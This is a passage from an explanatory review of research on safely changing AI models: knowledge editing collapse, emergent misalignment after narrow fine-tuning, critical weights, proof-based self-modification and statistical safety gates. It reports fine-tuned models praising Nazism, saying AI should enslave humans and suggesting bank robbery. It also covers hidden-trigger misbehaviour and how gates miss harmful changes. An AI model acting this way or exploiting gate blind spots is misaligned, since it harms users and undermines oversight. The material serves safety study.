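Yet the same kind of model took 10,000 edits without collapsing when the program calculated them all together. The network therefore had room for the new facts, and making the edits one at a time broke it. Liu and colleagues prove limits on how large the weights can become. If a method ignores earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier edits, the limit rises only with the logarithm of that number, and if it matches the joint calculation, the limit doesn't rise. These are worst cases under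 some assumptions, but the methods ranked in the same order in the experiments.

Their own method keeps the original weights and a running summary of every key so far, so after each edit it can produce the matrix that the joint calculation would have given. The proof doesn't cover editing several layers when a change to one alters the keys of the next. The table shows the method's results on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

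| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New fact given | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New fact given when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Answers to unrelated questions unchanged | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The third row is alarming because about nine in ten unrelated answers had changed, most of them by the 1,000th edit. On a second set of facts, about 37% stayed the same, which is better but still poor. The general knowledge score hardly moved, so this model would have passed a gate that relied on a broad exam.

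In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. They report that their own method, which protects those directions, largely preserves a model's general abilities, even in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well edited models follow instructions, and the performance of its new method on Llama 3.1 8B was already declining at 40 edits.

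In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one editing method's scores fell to near zero on several measures after only ten edits. That method uses a small network trained to edit the original model, and each edit takes the model further from the version the small network learned on. LiveEdit, a rival method built for long sequences of edits, remained steady through 100 edits to the same kind of model.

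The number of edits a model can withstand evidently depends more on the editing tool and the test than on the network's complexity. The models in these experiments are similar in size, but the number of edits they withstood differs by a factor of hundreds.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a small set of new examples, usually to teach it one skill, but it can change much more than that skill. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions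 unrelated to programming, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice.

To measure it, they asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The table also includes a replication on a Meta model, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

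| Model | Narrow training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | 41% |

Three comparisons help to isolate the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them, since giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests bad intent.

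The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers, not examples of them.

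Weaker models showed almost no emergent misalignment, and a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite found that it became more common as models got larger in two of three model families. These results give some support to the failure claim, but complexity itself may not be the cause. Larger models are also better at drawing general lessons from a few examples, which is useful when the examples are good.

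A gate could easily miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only when a certain trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the request. Asking for answers formatted as program code also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected. The damage also varies between questions, although in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would go wrong by using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Such predictions might help developers choose the gate's tests.

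### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened each one in the original model to see which would cause misalignment.

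The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. An unpleasant character would write bad advice, so training can easily fit the new examples by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits.

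A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that bad training also weakens features associated with giving clear, practical help. Strengthening one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Results on other companies' models are mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that misalignment fell to about 1% in some cases, but in two of the models, adjusting the features that caused misalignment most strongly did not reverse it across subjects.

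If this explanation is right, the skills are linked because they share features. Editing one skill changes a shared feature, which changes every other behaviour that uses it. A diagram of the architecture would not show this form of integration.

The toxic persona feature also gives early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, while tests still measured 0% misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

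### Undoing the damage

Wang and colleagues found the misalignment surprisingly easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. In a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

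Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that recovery is so simple. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

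Other repairs work only partly. Steering the Llama model towards honesty cut its misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), retraining models on one narrow skill reduced the misalignment caused by two of the training sets but had no effect on the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The proposed reason is that retraining helps only if it restores an ability that the bad training damaged, and the medical advice had not damaged this skill.

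Rollback avoids all this, because a model's weights are a file and loading a saved copy restores the old model exactly. But it also erases everything useful the model has learned since the copy was saved. Repair by retraining matters mainly when a developer wants to keep those gains, or finds the problem only after many later changes.

### One weight, or half of them

Some models fail if a single weight changes. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reset one of the 13 billion weights in Meta's LLaMA 2 13B to its value before training. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 5.9 to about 83,000, and its output became gibberish. Changing the corresponding weight in a neighbouring layer made no difference.

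Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested other weights of this kind, which an earlier study had named "super weights". Setting them to zero multiplied perplexity by 3,663 in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and by about 4,400 in the larger OLMo-7B. It also caused a collapse in three other models. Removing the largest weights from five further models had no measurable effect. Being large evidently doesn't make a weight critical, and those five models may have critical weights that this search missed.

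There is also evidence that trained networks are robust. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jaiswal and others, which found that engineers can prune 30% to 50% of a model's weights (set them to zero) without any retraining. Beyond a certain point, performance drops sharply. Engineers also routinely quantise models, storing weights with fewer digits, which slightly alters almost every weight. Here too there are important exceptions, because a few unusually large internal values need more precision than the rest. Removing whole layers is the closest of these changes to a change of architecture, and engineers have removed some middle layers with only modest losses. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so deleting one leaves the contributions of the others in place.

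Skills can be partly separable too. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method that weakened common-sense reasoning in six models from different developers while barely affecting their perplexity.

These findings are compatible, because the pruning in Jaiswal's study removes the smallest weights. If a model had ten critical weights, deleting 30% of all its weights at random would hit at least one of them 97% of the time. The network resembles the hub-based networks that Valdez and colleagues describe, which tolerate most failures but not the loss of the busiest hub. Measuring the size of a change would have caught ROME's fatal edits, but it is not enough, because a model can survive losing half its weights and still fail after losing a single critical one.

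Critical weights are also a bad place to make improvements. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, from 100 to 8,192 of them, its score on a science quiz fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised the score to 64%, and a coordinated adjustment across those whole layers raised it to 69%. At least in this model, the safer changes were spread across many weights, so the new skill didn't depend on any single one.

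A gate can protect the critical weights with little computation. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes of activity on all 1,000 texts Subramanian and colleagues tried, and the search took minutes on one processor. Finding shared features is harder. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by comparing models they already knew were misaligned, using questions they knew would reveal it. They don't know how well the method would work for a side effect nobody had yet noticed.

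## Proving a change safe before making it

Tests check only a sample of what a modified system does, which is how an edited network could keep its exam score while most of its unrelated answers changed. A mathematical proof can cover every case. For example, a line of algebra can show, without running the program, that a program that doubles any whole number always returns an even number. Requiring a proof of safety for every change would keep out all harmful changes, provided that each proof was about the right property and started from true assumptions.

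### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. (Kurt Gödel was the logician who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.) The machine starts with four things:

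- A utility function gives a number to each situation, such as the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
- The axioms are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe how each instruction changes its memory, what each operation costs, what its designers know about its surroundings, its own initial program and the utility function.
- A problem solver does the machine's ordinary work, perhaps badly at first.
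- A proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and tries out short programs that write proofs.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.
2. It builds a proof line by line. Every line is an axiom, a direct reading of the machine's memory, or a consequence of earlier lines, and the machine has no instruction that could add an invalid line.
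3. It checks whether the last line is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain moment gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If so, and if that moment has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to the candidate.

The last step avoids the kind of out-of-date check that emptied Amazon's DNS record, because the proof is about one particular moment and the machine doesn't act if that moment has passed.

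If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching for something better. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A candidate takes two hours to install and doubles the rate, but deletes the searcher, so the machine would earn 1,996 points by installing it. If another 100 hours of searching would find a candidate that triples the rate and also takes two hours to install, waiting would earn 2,794. The target theorem for the first candidate is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber's main theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning it is worth more than waiting for whatever the searcher would have found later.

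The same rule protects the machine's goals. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

### Why it has not been practical

The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that halves with every extra bit of length. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, and a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, gets one part in 10^30. Schmidhuber proves that this strategy is as fast as any other up to a constant factor, but that factor is the inverse of the program's share. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original, slow one. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems a designer should build in to shorten the search.

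The other difficulty is that the axioms have to be true in practice, while the theorem assumes only that they are consistent. An axiom stating that memory never loses a bit is consistent, but a faulty chip makes it false. Schmidhuber suggests axioms that hold with a certain probability, which would work for hardware with a known error rate. It is much less clear how anyone would write axioms describing the people an AI assistant talks to.

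### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's theorem says that the changes the machine makes are good ones. It doesn't say that the machine can find proofs for the changes that matter most, such as building a better version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, identified a reason to doubt that it can. Their "tiling" agents are ones that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The obstacle arises in a few steps:

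1. An agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some logical system *T*, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*.
3. It can't examine each of the successor's future actions, because a faster successor should find actions that the agent hasn't thought of. So it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor does will be safe.
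4. All it knows about those actions is that the successor will have proved them safe in *T*. It therefore has to prove, in *T*, that if *T* proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", then *T* already proves *S*.

So the agent can vouch only for actions that *T* already proves safe individually, which doesn't help with actions it hasn't thought of. It can't add the guarantee to *T* as an axiom either. If *T* implied that all its own theorems are true, including 0 = 1 if that were a theorem, then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove that 0 = 1.

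Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Add to *T* the assumption that *S* is false. The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove *S*, which means that the new assumption doesn't contradict *T*. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. The assumption must then contradict *T*, which means that *T* proves *S*.

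The obstacle also seems to affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its searcher. The natural argument is that a faster searcher finds good rewrites sooner. But this assumes that the rewrites it proves to be good really are good, which Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving in general.

This obstacle does not depend on the agent's complexity. A very simple agent faces it if its logic includes arithmetic, even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

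### Ways round it

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic. If *T*₂ consists of *T*₁ plus an axiom that everything *T*₁ proves is true, an agent using *T*₂ can trust a successor using *T*₁. But each generation can then prove less than the last, and a stack of 100 logics runs out after 100 generations. Logicians know of endless chains of such logics, but these can lead to the "procrastination paradox". An agent that has to press a button eventually proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the task to the successor. Every successor does the same, and none of them ever presses the button.

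Another way is to require every successor to keep the same proof checker. The agent then only has to confirm that the checker's code is unchanged, which is easy, and it trusts that the checker is reliable, as engineers do. No generation can ever improve the checker or its logic, but that limitation may be worth accepting in a system meant to be safe.

A third option is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve their successors, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Even if an agent is 99.9% sure of each successor, the small risks accumulate over many changes.

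Limiting proof length doesn't by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. People often cite this theorem as evidence that nobody can verify software.

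The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks *P*, and choose some program *q* that has it. For any program *M* and input *w*, write a new program that first runs *M* on *w* and then, if *M* stops, behaves exactly like *q*. The new program has *P* if *M* stops and lacks it otherwise. An algorithm that could always detect *P* would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (If a program that never answers has *P*, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.)

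The words "arbitrary" and "always" are essential to the theorem. An algorithm can still prove *P* for many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. A gate can treat "don't know" as a rejection, so it never accepts a harmful change but turns down some good ones. Schmidhuber similarly replies that the Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove. A programmer can also write a program with a proof in mind. A self-modifying system chooses which changes to propose, so it could propose only those it can prove safe.

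### seL4, a program written to be proved

The kernel of an operating system controls memory and decides what every other program may do, so a bug in it can affect the whole machine. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, designed a small kernel called seL4 so that they could prove it correct. In 2009 they announced a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves only as its specification allows. For example, no input can make the code crash or write to memory it shouldn't touch.

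The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including about nine on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. It assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct, although later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

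The developers made the proof feasible by first limiting how the parts of the kernel could interact, which reduced what Perrow calls interactive complexity. The kernel handles one request at a time, checks for interruptions at only a few points, and is written without some features of C that are hard to reason about.

They also reported what it cost to repair the proof after some changes to the kernel:

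| Change | Extent of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day's design and programming | Less than a person-week |
| Single-use permissions for answering messages | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |
| Interrupts and memory management | 12% of an early prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The second change was small but took a lot of work to verify. Earlier proofs relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under strict conditions, but now it had to do so while handling a message. Some facts used in the proofs were no longer true, and the developers had to prove their replacements for the whole kernel.

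This is some of the best evidence for the self-modification claim. The effort of checking a change depended much more on how many other parts relied on what it altered than on how much code it altered. But the developers did manage to check it, and better theorem-proving software could reduce the large amount of human labour required.

### Can a changing system stay certified?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. His preprint represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that takes any program and returns its next version. He then asks whether a program keeps its status, meaning that it is safe both before and after the change or unsafe both times. He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every program,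 under three conditions:

- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.
- If two programs behave identically, so do their next versions.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's status, but it does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and predict whether its next version will be safe. In his own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ removes its answers to every input except zero. No program is safe after this change, so a trivial algorithm that always answers "unsafe" predicts correctly. The question that no algorithm can answer in this example is whether the original program was safe.

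His conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose, for example, that the new version stops answering from the first input to which the old version answered zero. Predicting whether the new version is safe then requires knowing whether the old version ever answers zero, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The third condition excludes the systems that matter most here, those with a gate that installs only changes that come with a valid proof of safety. In these systems Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the allowed changes can avoid the result, but the system then loses some ability to improve. The second condition is also unrealistic, because an AI that edits programs works from their code and may edit two programs quite differently even if they behave the same.

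Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any question about one of them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a search can take impossibly long, and gives chess as an example. He is right about exhaustive search, but the seL4 proof didn't need one because it covered whole classes of states at once.

He also rejects having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI must be equally general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that any checker that finishes its work can have looked at only a limited sample of behaviour. A proof checker is an exception, as the doubling program shows. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short program can check one by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones.

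In proof-carrying code, the system that proposes a change must supply a proof that the change is safe, and a simple checker verifies it. The checker can stay the same size however complex the system becomes, which contradicts the strongest form of the checking premise. But the proofs get longer, and the system may be unable to find them.

### What has to stay fixed during a change

The proof checker has to stay intact while it checks a change. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) makes the more general point that in any self-modification one part of a system acts on another, so the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified at least until the change is complete.

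Perrier's main concern is whether a system remains the same system after changing the tests by which it recognises itself. The preprint represents the update as an operator *U*, the system's tests as *D* and its description of itself as *R*. (An operator is a rule that turns one state into another.) Two operators commute if their order makes no difference, and the commutator [*U*, *D*] = *UD* − *DU* is then zero. If *R* is built from *D* and from operators that commute with *U*, then

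[*U*, *R*] = Σ *A*ⱼ[*U*, *D*]*B*ⱼ

where the *A*s and *B*s depend on how *R* is built. So if an update interferes with the tests, it generally interferes with the self-description too, unless the terms happen to cancel.

For example, suppose a system calls an answer good if it scores at least 50, and reports that 60% of its answers are good. If an update lowers the pass mark to 30, it might report 80% for the same answers. The system would appear to have improved when only its standard had changed. A gate can avoid this by applying the old pass mark to the new version's answers.

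Perrier's theorem is about identity, and the preprint doesn't show that such a system would be unsafe. It is also unclear which real systems the theorem covers. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that uses tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. Perrier lists it as a system whose updates can alter its own tests, but elsewhere includes it among systems that keep their benchmarks fixed.

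A program can easily meet the requirement that something stay fixed during a single change by editing a copy of itself, as Turchin recommended. No part has to stay fixed forever, because one part can replace a second, which can later replace the first.

This becomes riskier over many changes. If each gate lets through a slightly more lenient successor, the standard can drift a long way without any large step. Perrier cites earlier work which found that anyone building an actual Gödel machine must choose between an endless series of evaluators and one they declare fixed. Ordinary software teams in effect choose the fixed evaluator by keeping records and release procedures outside the program. A self-modifying AI could work the same way if it were unable to edit those outside records and procedures.

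### Complexity, generality or design

A program of about ten lines can search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for more than 250 years. The seL4 kernel is nearly a thousand times longer, yet its developers proved far more about it. So complexity doesn't make a program impossible to verify. Rice's theorem applies regardless of a program's size or complexity. It shows that no verifier can work for every program, but a self-modifying system doesn't need one that does.

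Complexity increases the effort a proof takes. At seL4's rate, a proof for a system of 30 million lines, roughly the scale of the Linux kernel, would take about 70,000 person-years. That estimate is optimistic for code whose parts depend heavily on one another, because it assumes that effort grows only in proportion to length.

Neural networks are hard to prove safe mainly because they were not designed for proof. The seL4 team could write down exactly what the kernel should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for a language model, since "gives no harmful advice" is not a statement that a proof checker can process. Without a specification, even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some networks, such as that small changes to an image won't alter how a network labels it, but such proofs would not have caught the models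 that became malicious after learning to write insecure code.

Developers could still prove useful things about the software around the model. The proof checker, the program that installs changes and the rollback system can all be small, and engineers can specify exactly what each should do. Developers could also run the AI on a verified kernel that keeps it from editing these programs. This would protect them and the saved copies of the model even if a new set of weights behaved badly, but developers would still have to rely on tests to decide whether to accept those weights.

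## Testing a change before accepting it

Deciding whether to accept a change to a model's weights usually has to depend on a test. The test can accept a harmful change (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). A stricter pass mark means fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

### How small errors add up

Small risks add up over a series of changes. If each change has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and still passing the acceptance test, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful change has been accepted is about 10% after 100 changes and 63% after 1,000.

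A gate's errors may well not be independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the gate has a blind spot, and that one change in ten does the kind of harm it would then miss. The average risk of accepting a harmful change is still 0.1% per change. But after 1,000 changes, there is a 99% chance that the gate has accepted no harmful changes and a 1% chance that it has accepted about 100. Rollback is less likely to help if the gate has a blind spot, because developers who rely on the same tests afterwards will have it too.

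The total risk stays limited if the gate's accuracy improves fast enough. If the chance of accepting something harmful at the *n*th change is 0.01/*n*², the chances add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.6%, over an endless series of changes. But the gate could then make only one error in a million at the 100th change and one in 100 million at the 1,000th. To show with 95% confidence that it is that accurate, developers would have to test it on about 3 million harmful changes by the 100th step and 300 million by the 1,000th, and it would have to reject them all.

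### Bounded risk and unbounded progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a gate can't follow such a schedule and still let the system improve. Let δₙ be the share of harmful changes that the gate would accept at step *n*, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the share of safe ones. The preprint demands two things together:

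- Bounded risk means that the sum of all the δₙ is finite, which leaves some chance of never accepting a harmful change.
- Unbounded progress means that the sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

Either is easy alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. To see why they conflict, suppose the gate gives each change a score. The scores of safe and harmful changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x* standard deviations and Δ is the distance between the averages, the best possible gate has

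TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

With Δ = 1, a pass mark that admits 1% of harmful changes admits only 9.2% of safe ones. Reducing the share of harmful changes admitted to 0.1% reduces the share of safe ones to 1.8%, and reducing it to one in a million leaves fewer than one safe change in 10,000. Under the 0.01/*n*² schedule, this gate would accept an average of about 0.25 safe changes in total, even if it examined an endless series of safe changes.

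Scrivens's main theorem extends this beyond bell curves. It uses a standard inequality, TPR ≤ *C*δ^β, where *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls as 1/*n*^*p*, then TPRₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^(*p*β), and the sum of these is finite whenever *p*β is greater than 1. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Safe and harmful changes overlap, so no result that the gate can observe occurs only with safe changes.
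- The gate doesn't get steadily better at telling them apart.
- δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that with a slower schedule, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the best gate may be able to meet both demands.

### What a finite number of changes requires

Every real system makes a finite number of changes. The sums for risk and progress are then both finite whichever gate it uses, so the infinite-horizon theorem doesn't distinguish a good gate from a bad one. Scrivens therefore also calculates the most that a gate can accept in *N* steps if its δs add up to *B*, which is *N* × TPR(*B*/*N*). The table uses Δ = 1 and *B* = 1, and assumes that every proposal is safe.

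| Proposals | Share of harmful changes the gate would accept | Safe changes accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 |

Scrivens compares the last figure with the 500,000 changes that a gate would accept if it passed half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones.

The large gap depends on Δ staying at 1. Averaging the scores of *k* independent tests of the same quality raises Δ to √*k*. To accept half of the safe changes under the table's conditions, a gate needs 6 such tests for 100 proposals, 10 for 1,000 and 23 for a million. So about four times as much testing per change is enough for 10,000 times as many changes. As with backups, this only works if the tests fail independently. The assumption that the gate doesn't improve is essentially the checking premise, which the theorem takes for granted.

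The risk condition also treats every false acceptance as permanent. If a gate accepts something harmful 0.1% of the time and rollback undoes 99% of those changes before they cause lasting damage, the chance of lasting damage is one in 100,000 per change, or about 1% over 1,000 changes.

### A gate that only measures size

Scrivens also describes a gate that makes no false acceptances. Suppose a neural network steers a robot around obstacles, and on a fixed set of journeys the robot always stays at least 0.326 units away from them. Suppose too that changing the network's weights by a distance *x* moves the robot's path by at most 44.57*x*, where 44.57 is called a Lipschitz constant. Then any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, can't cause a collision on those journeys. The gate accepts every change inside this ball and rejects all others, without running the robot.

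These figures come from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026). The ball gate accepted all 500 changes proposed to a 240-weight network, and none was harmful. Eighteen gates that had learned from examples all failed the two conditions. But the comparison is uneven, because the changes in the ball test were about 30 times smaller than those the learned gates judged. The ball gate would reject practically all changes of the larger size, since a typical one is about 21 times the ball's radius.

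The learned gates were also at a disadvantage because most of them used only the weights, or a summary of them, without running the modified controller. One, a deep network, classified all its training examples correctly but accepted new safe changes only slightly more often than new harmful ones, in a ratio of 66 to 52. When three existing methods for safe robot learning could run the controller in full, two of them made no false acceptances. Scrivens replies that they were in effect running the full safety check, which takes 410 milliseconds instead of 0.01. But 0.4 seconds is a short time to spend checking a change that matters, although a full check of a language model would take far longer.

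The theorem also probably does not explain why the learned gates failed. The experiment defines every set of weights as either safe or harmful, so the two groups do not overlap for a gate with access to all the weights. The ball gate, too, is a rule that accepts or rejects weights, and it avoids the impossibility because it has reliable information about the region it accepts. How much information a gate has about a change matters more than whether it is called a classifier or a verifier.

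The ball method gives some support to the checking premise. As the network grew from 84 to 17,408 weights, the radius that Scrivens could prove safe shrank nearly 300-fold, while the radius estimated from sample changes shrank less than threefold. So the larger network was not much more fragile, but the proof had to account for many more ways a change might break it.

A small ball also limits improvement. The robot's performance rose by only about 3% inside a single ball. To improve further, the system must move to a new point, run the full check there and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B language model, moving its weights 234 times as far as one ball would allow, with no detected violations. But the Lipschitz constant was an estimate, and the model counted as safe if it passed a set of prompts. Testing with a stricter set of 50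 prompts revealed 20 violations that the simpler check had missed. Each new ball therefore starts from an ordinary test, and errors in these tests can accumulate.

### Improvements that damage learning

A change can also raise a system's score today while making it worse at learning tomorrow. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, analyse this risk with tools from statistics. They divide what an agent can change into five parts:

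- The algorithm is the procedure by which it learns from examples, including how large its adjustments are and when it stops.
- The representation is the family of rules it can choose from.
- The architecture is how its parts connect, which also affects what rules it can express.
- The substrate is the machine and memory it runs on.
- The metacognitive part decides which changes to consider and accept, so it includes the gate.

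Capacity is what matters for most of these. The three researchers measure it by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least *k*" can give either answer for one number. For two numbers, they can't give yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so their capacity is 1.

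A family that can fit any pattern of answers to 1,000 examples will fit those 1,000 perfectly even if the answers are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will do well on new ones. For a family of capacity *K* and *m* examples, the gap between measured and true error is, with high probability, at most about

√(*K*/*m*)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, the gap is up to about 10 percentage points. If the agent raises its capacity to 400 and collects no more data, the limit doubles to 20.

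Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning reliably from any source of data if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. For example, a family containing a single rule has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can move among all such families can reach every rule. Changing the algorithm can't restore the guarantee once capacity is infinite. Changing the substrate usually makes no difference, although an agent moved to a machine with fixed memory may no longer be able to learn even the simple "at least *k*" rules for arbitrarily large numbers.

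Extra capacity nearly always helps an agent fit the data it already has. Each extension raises the measured score a little, so an agent that accepts every immediate gain keeps extending itself until the score no longer predicts how it will do on new cases. The proof that this must happen relies on the strong assumption that the score also rewards capacity for its own sake. Without that assumption, the problem can still occur but isn't inevitable. The agent also looks only one step ahead, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine compares each change with the value of continuing to search.

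### The two-gate rule

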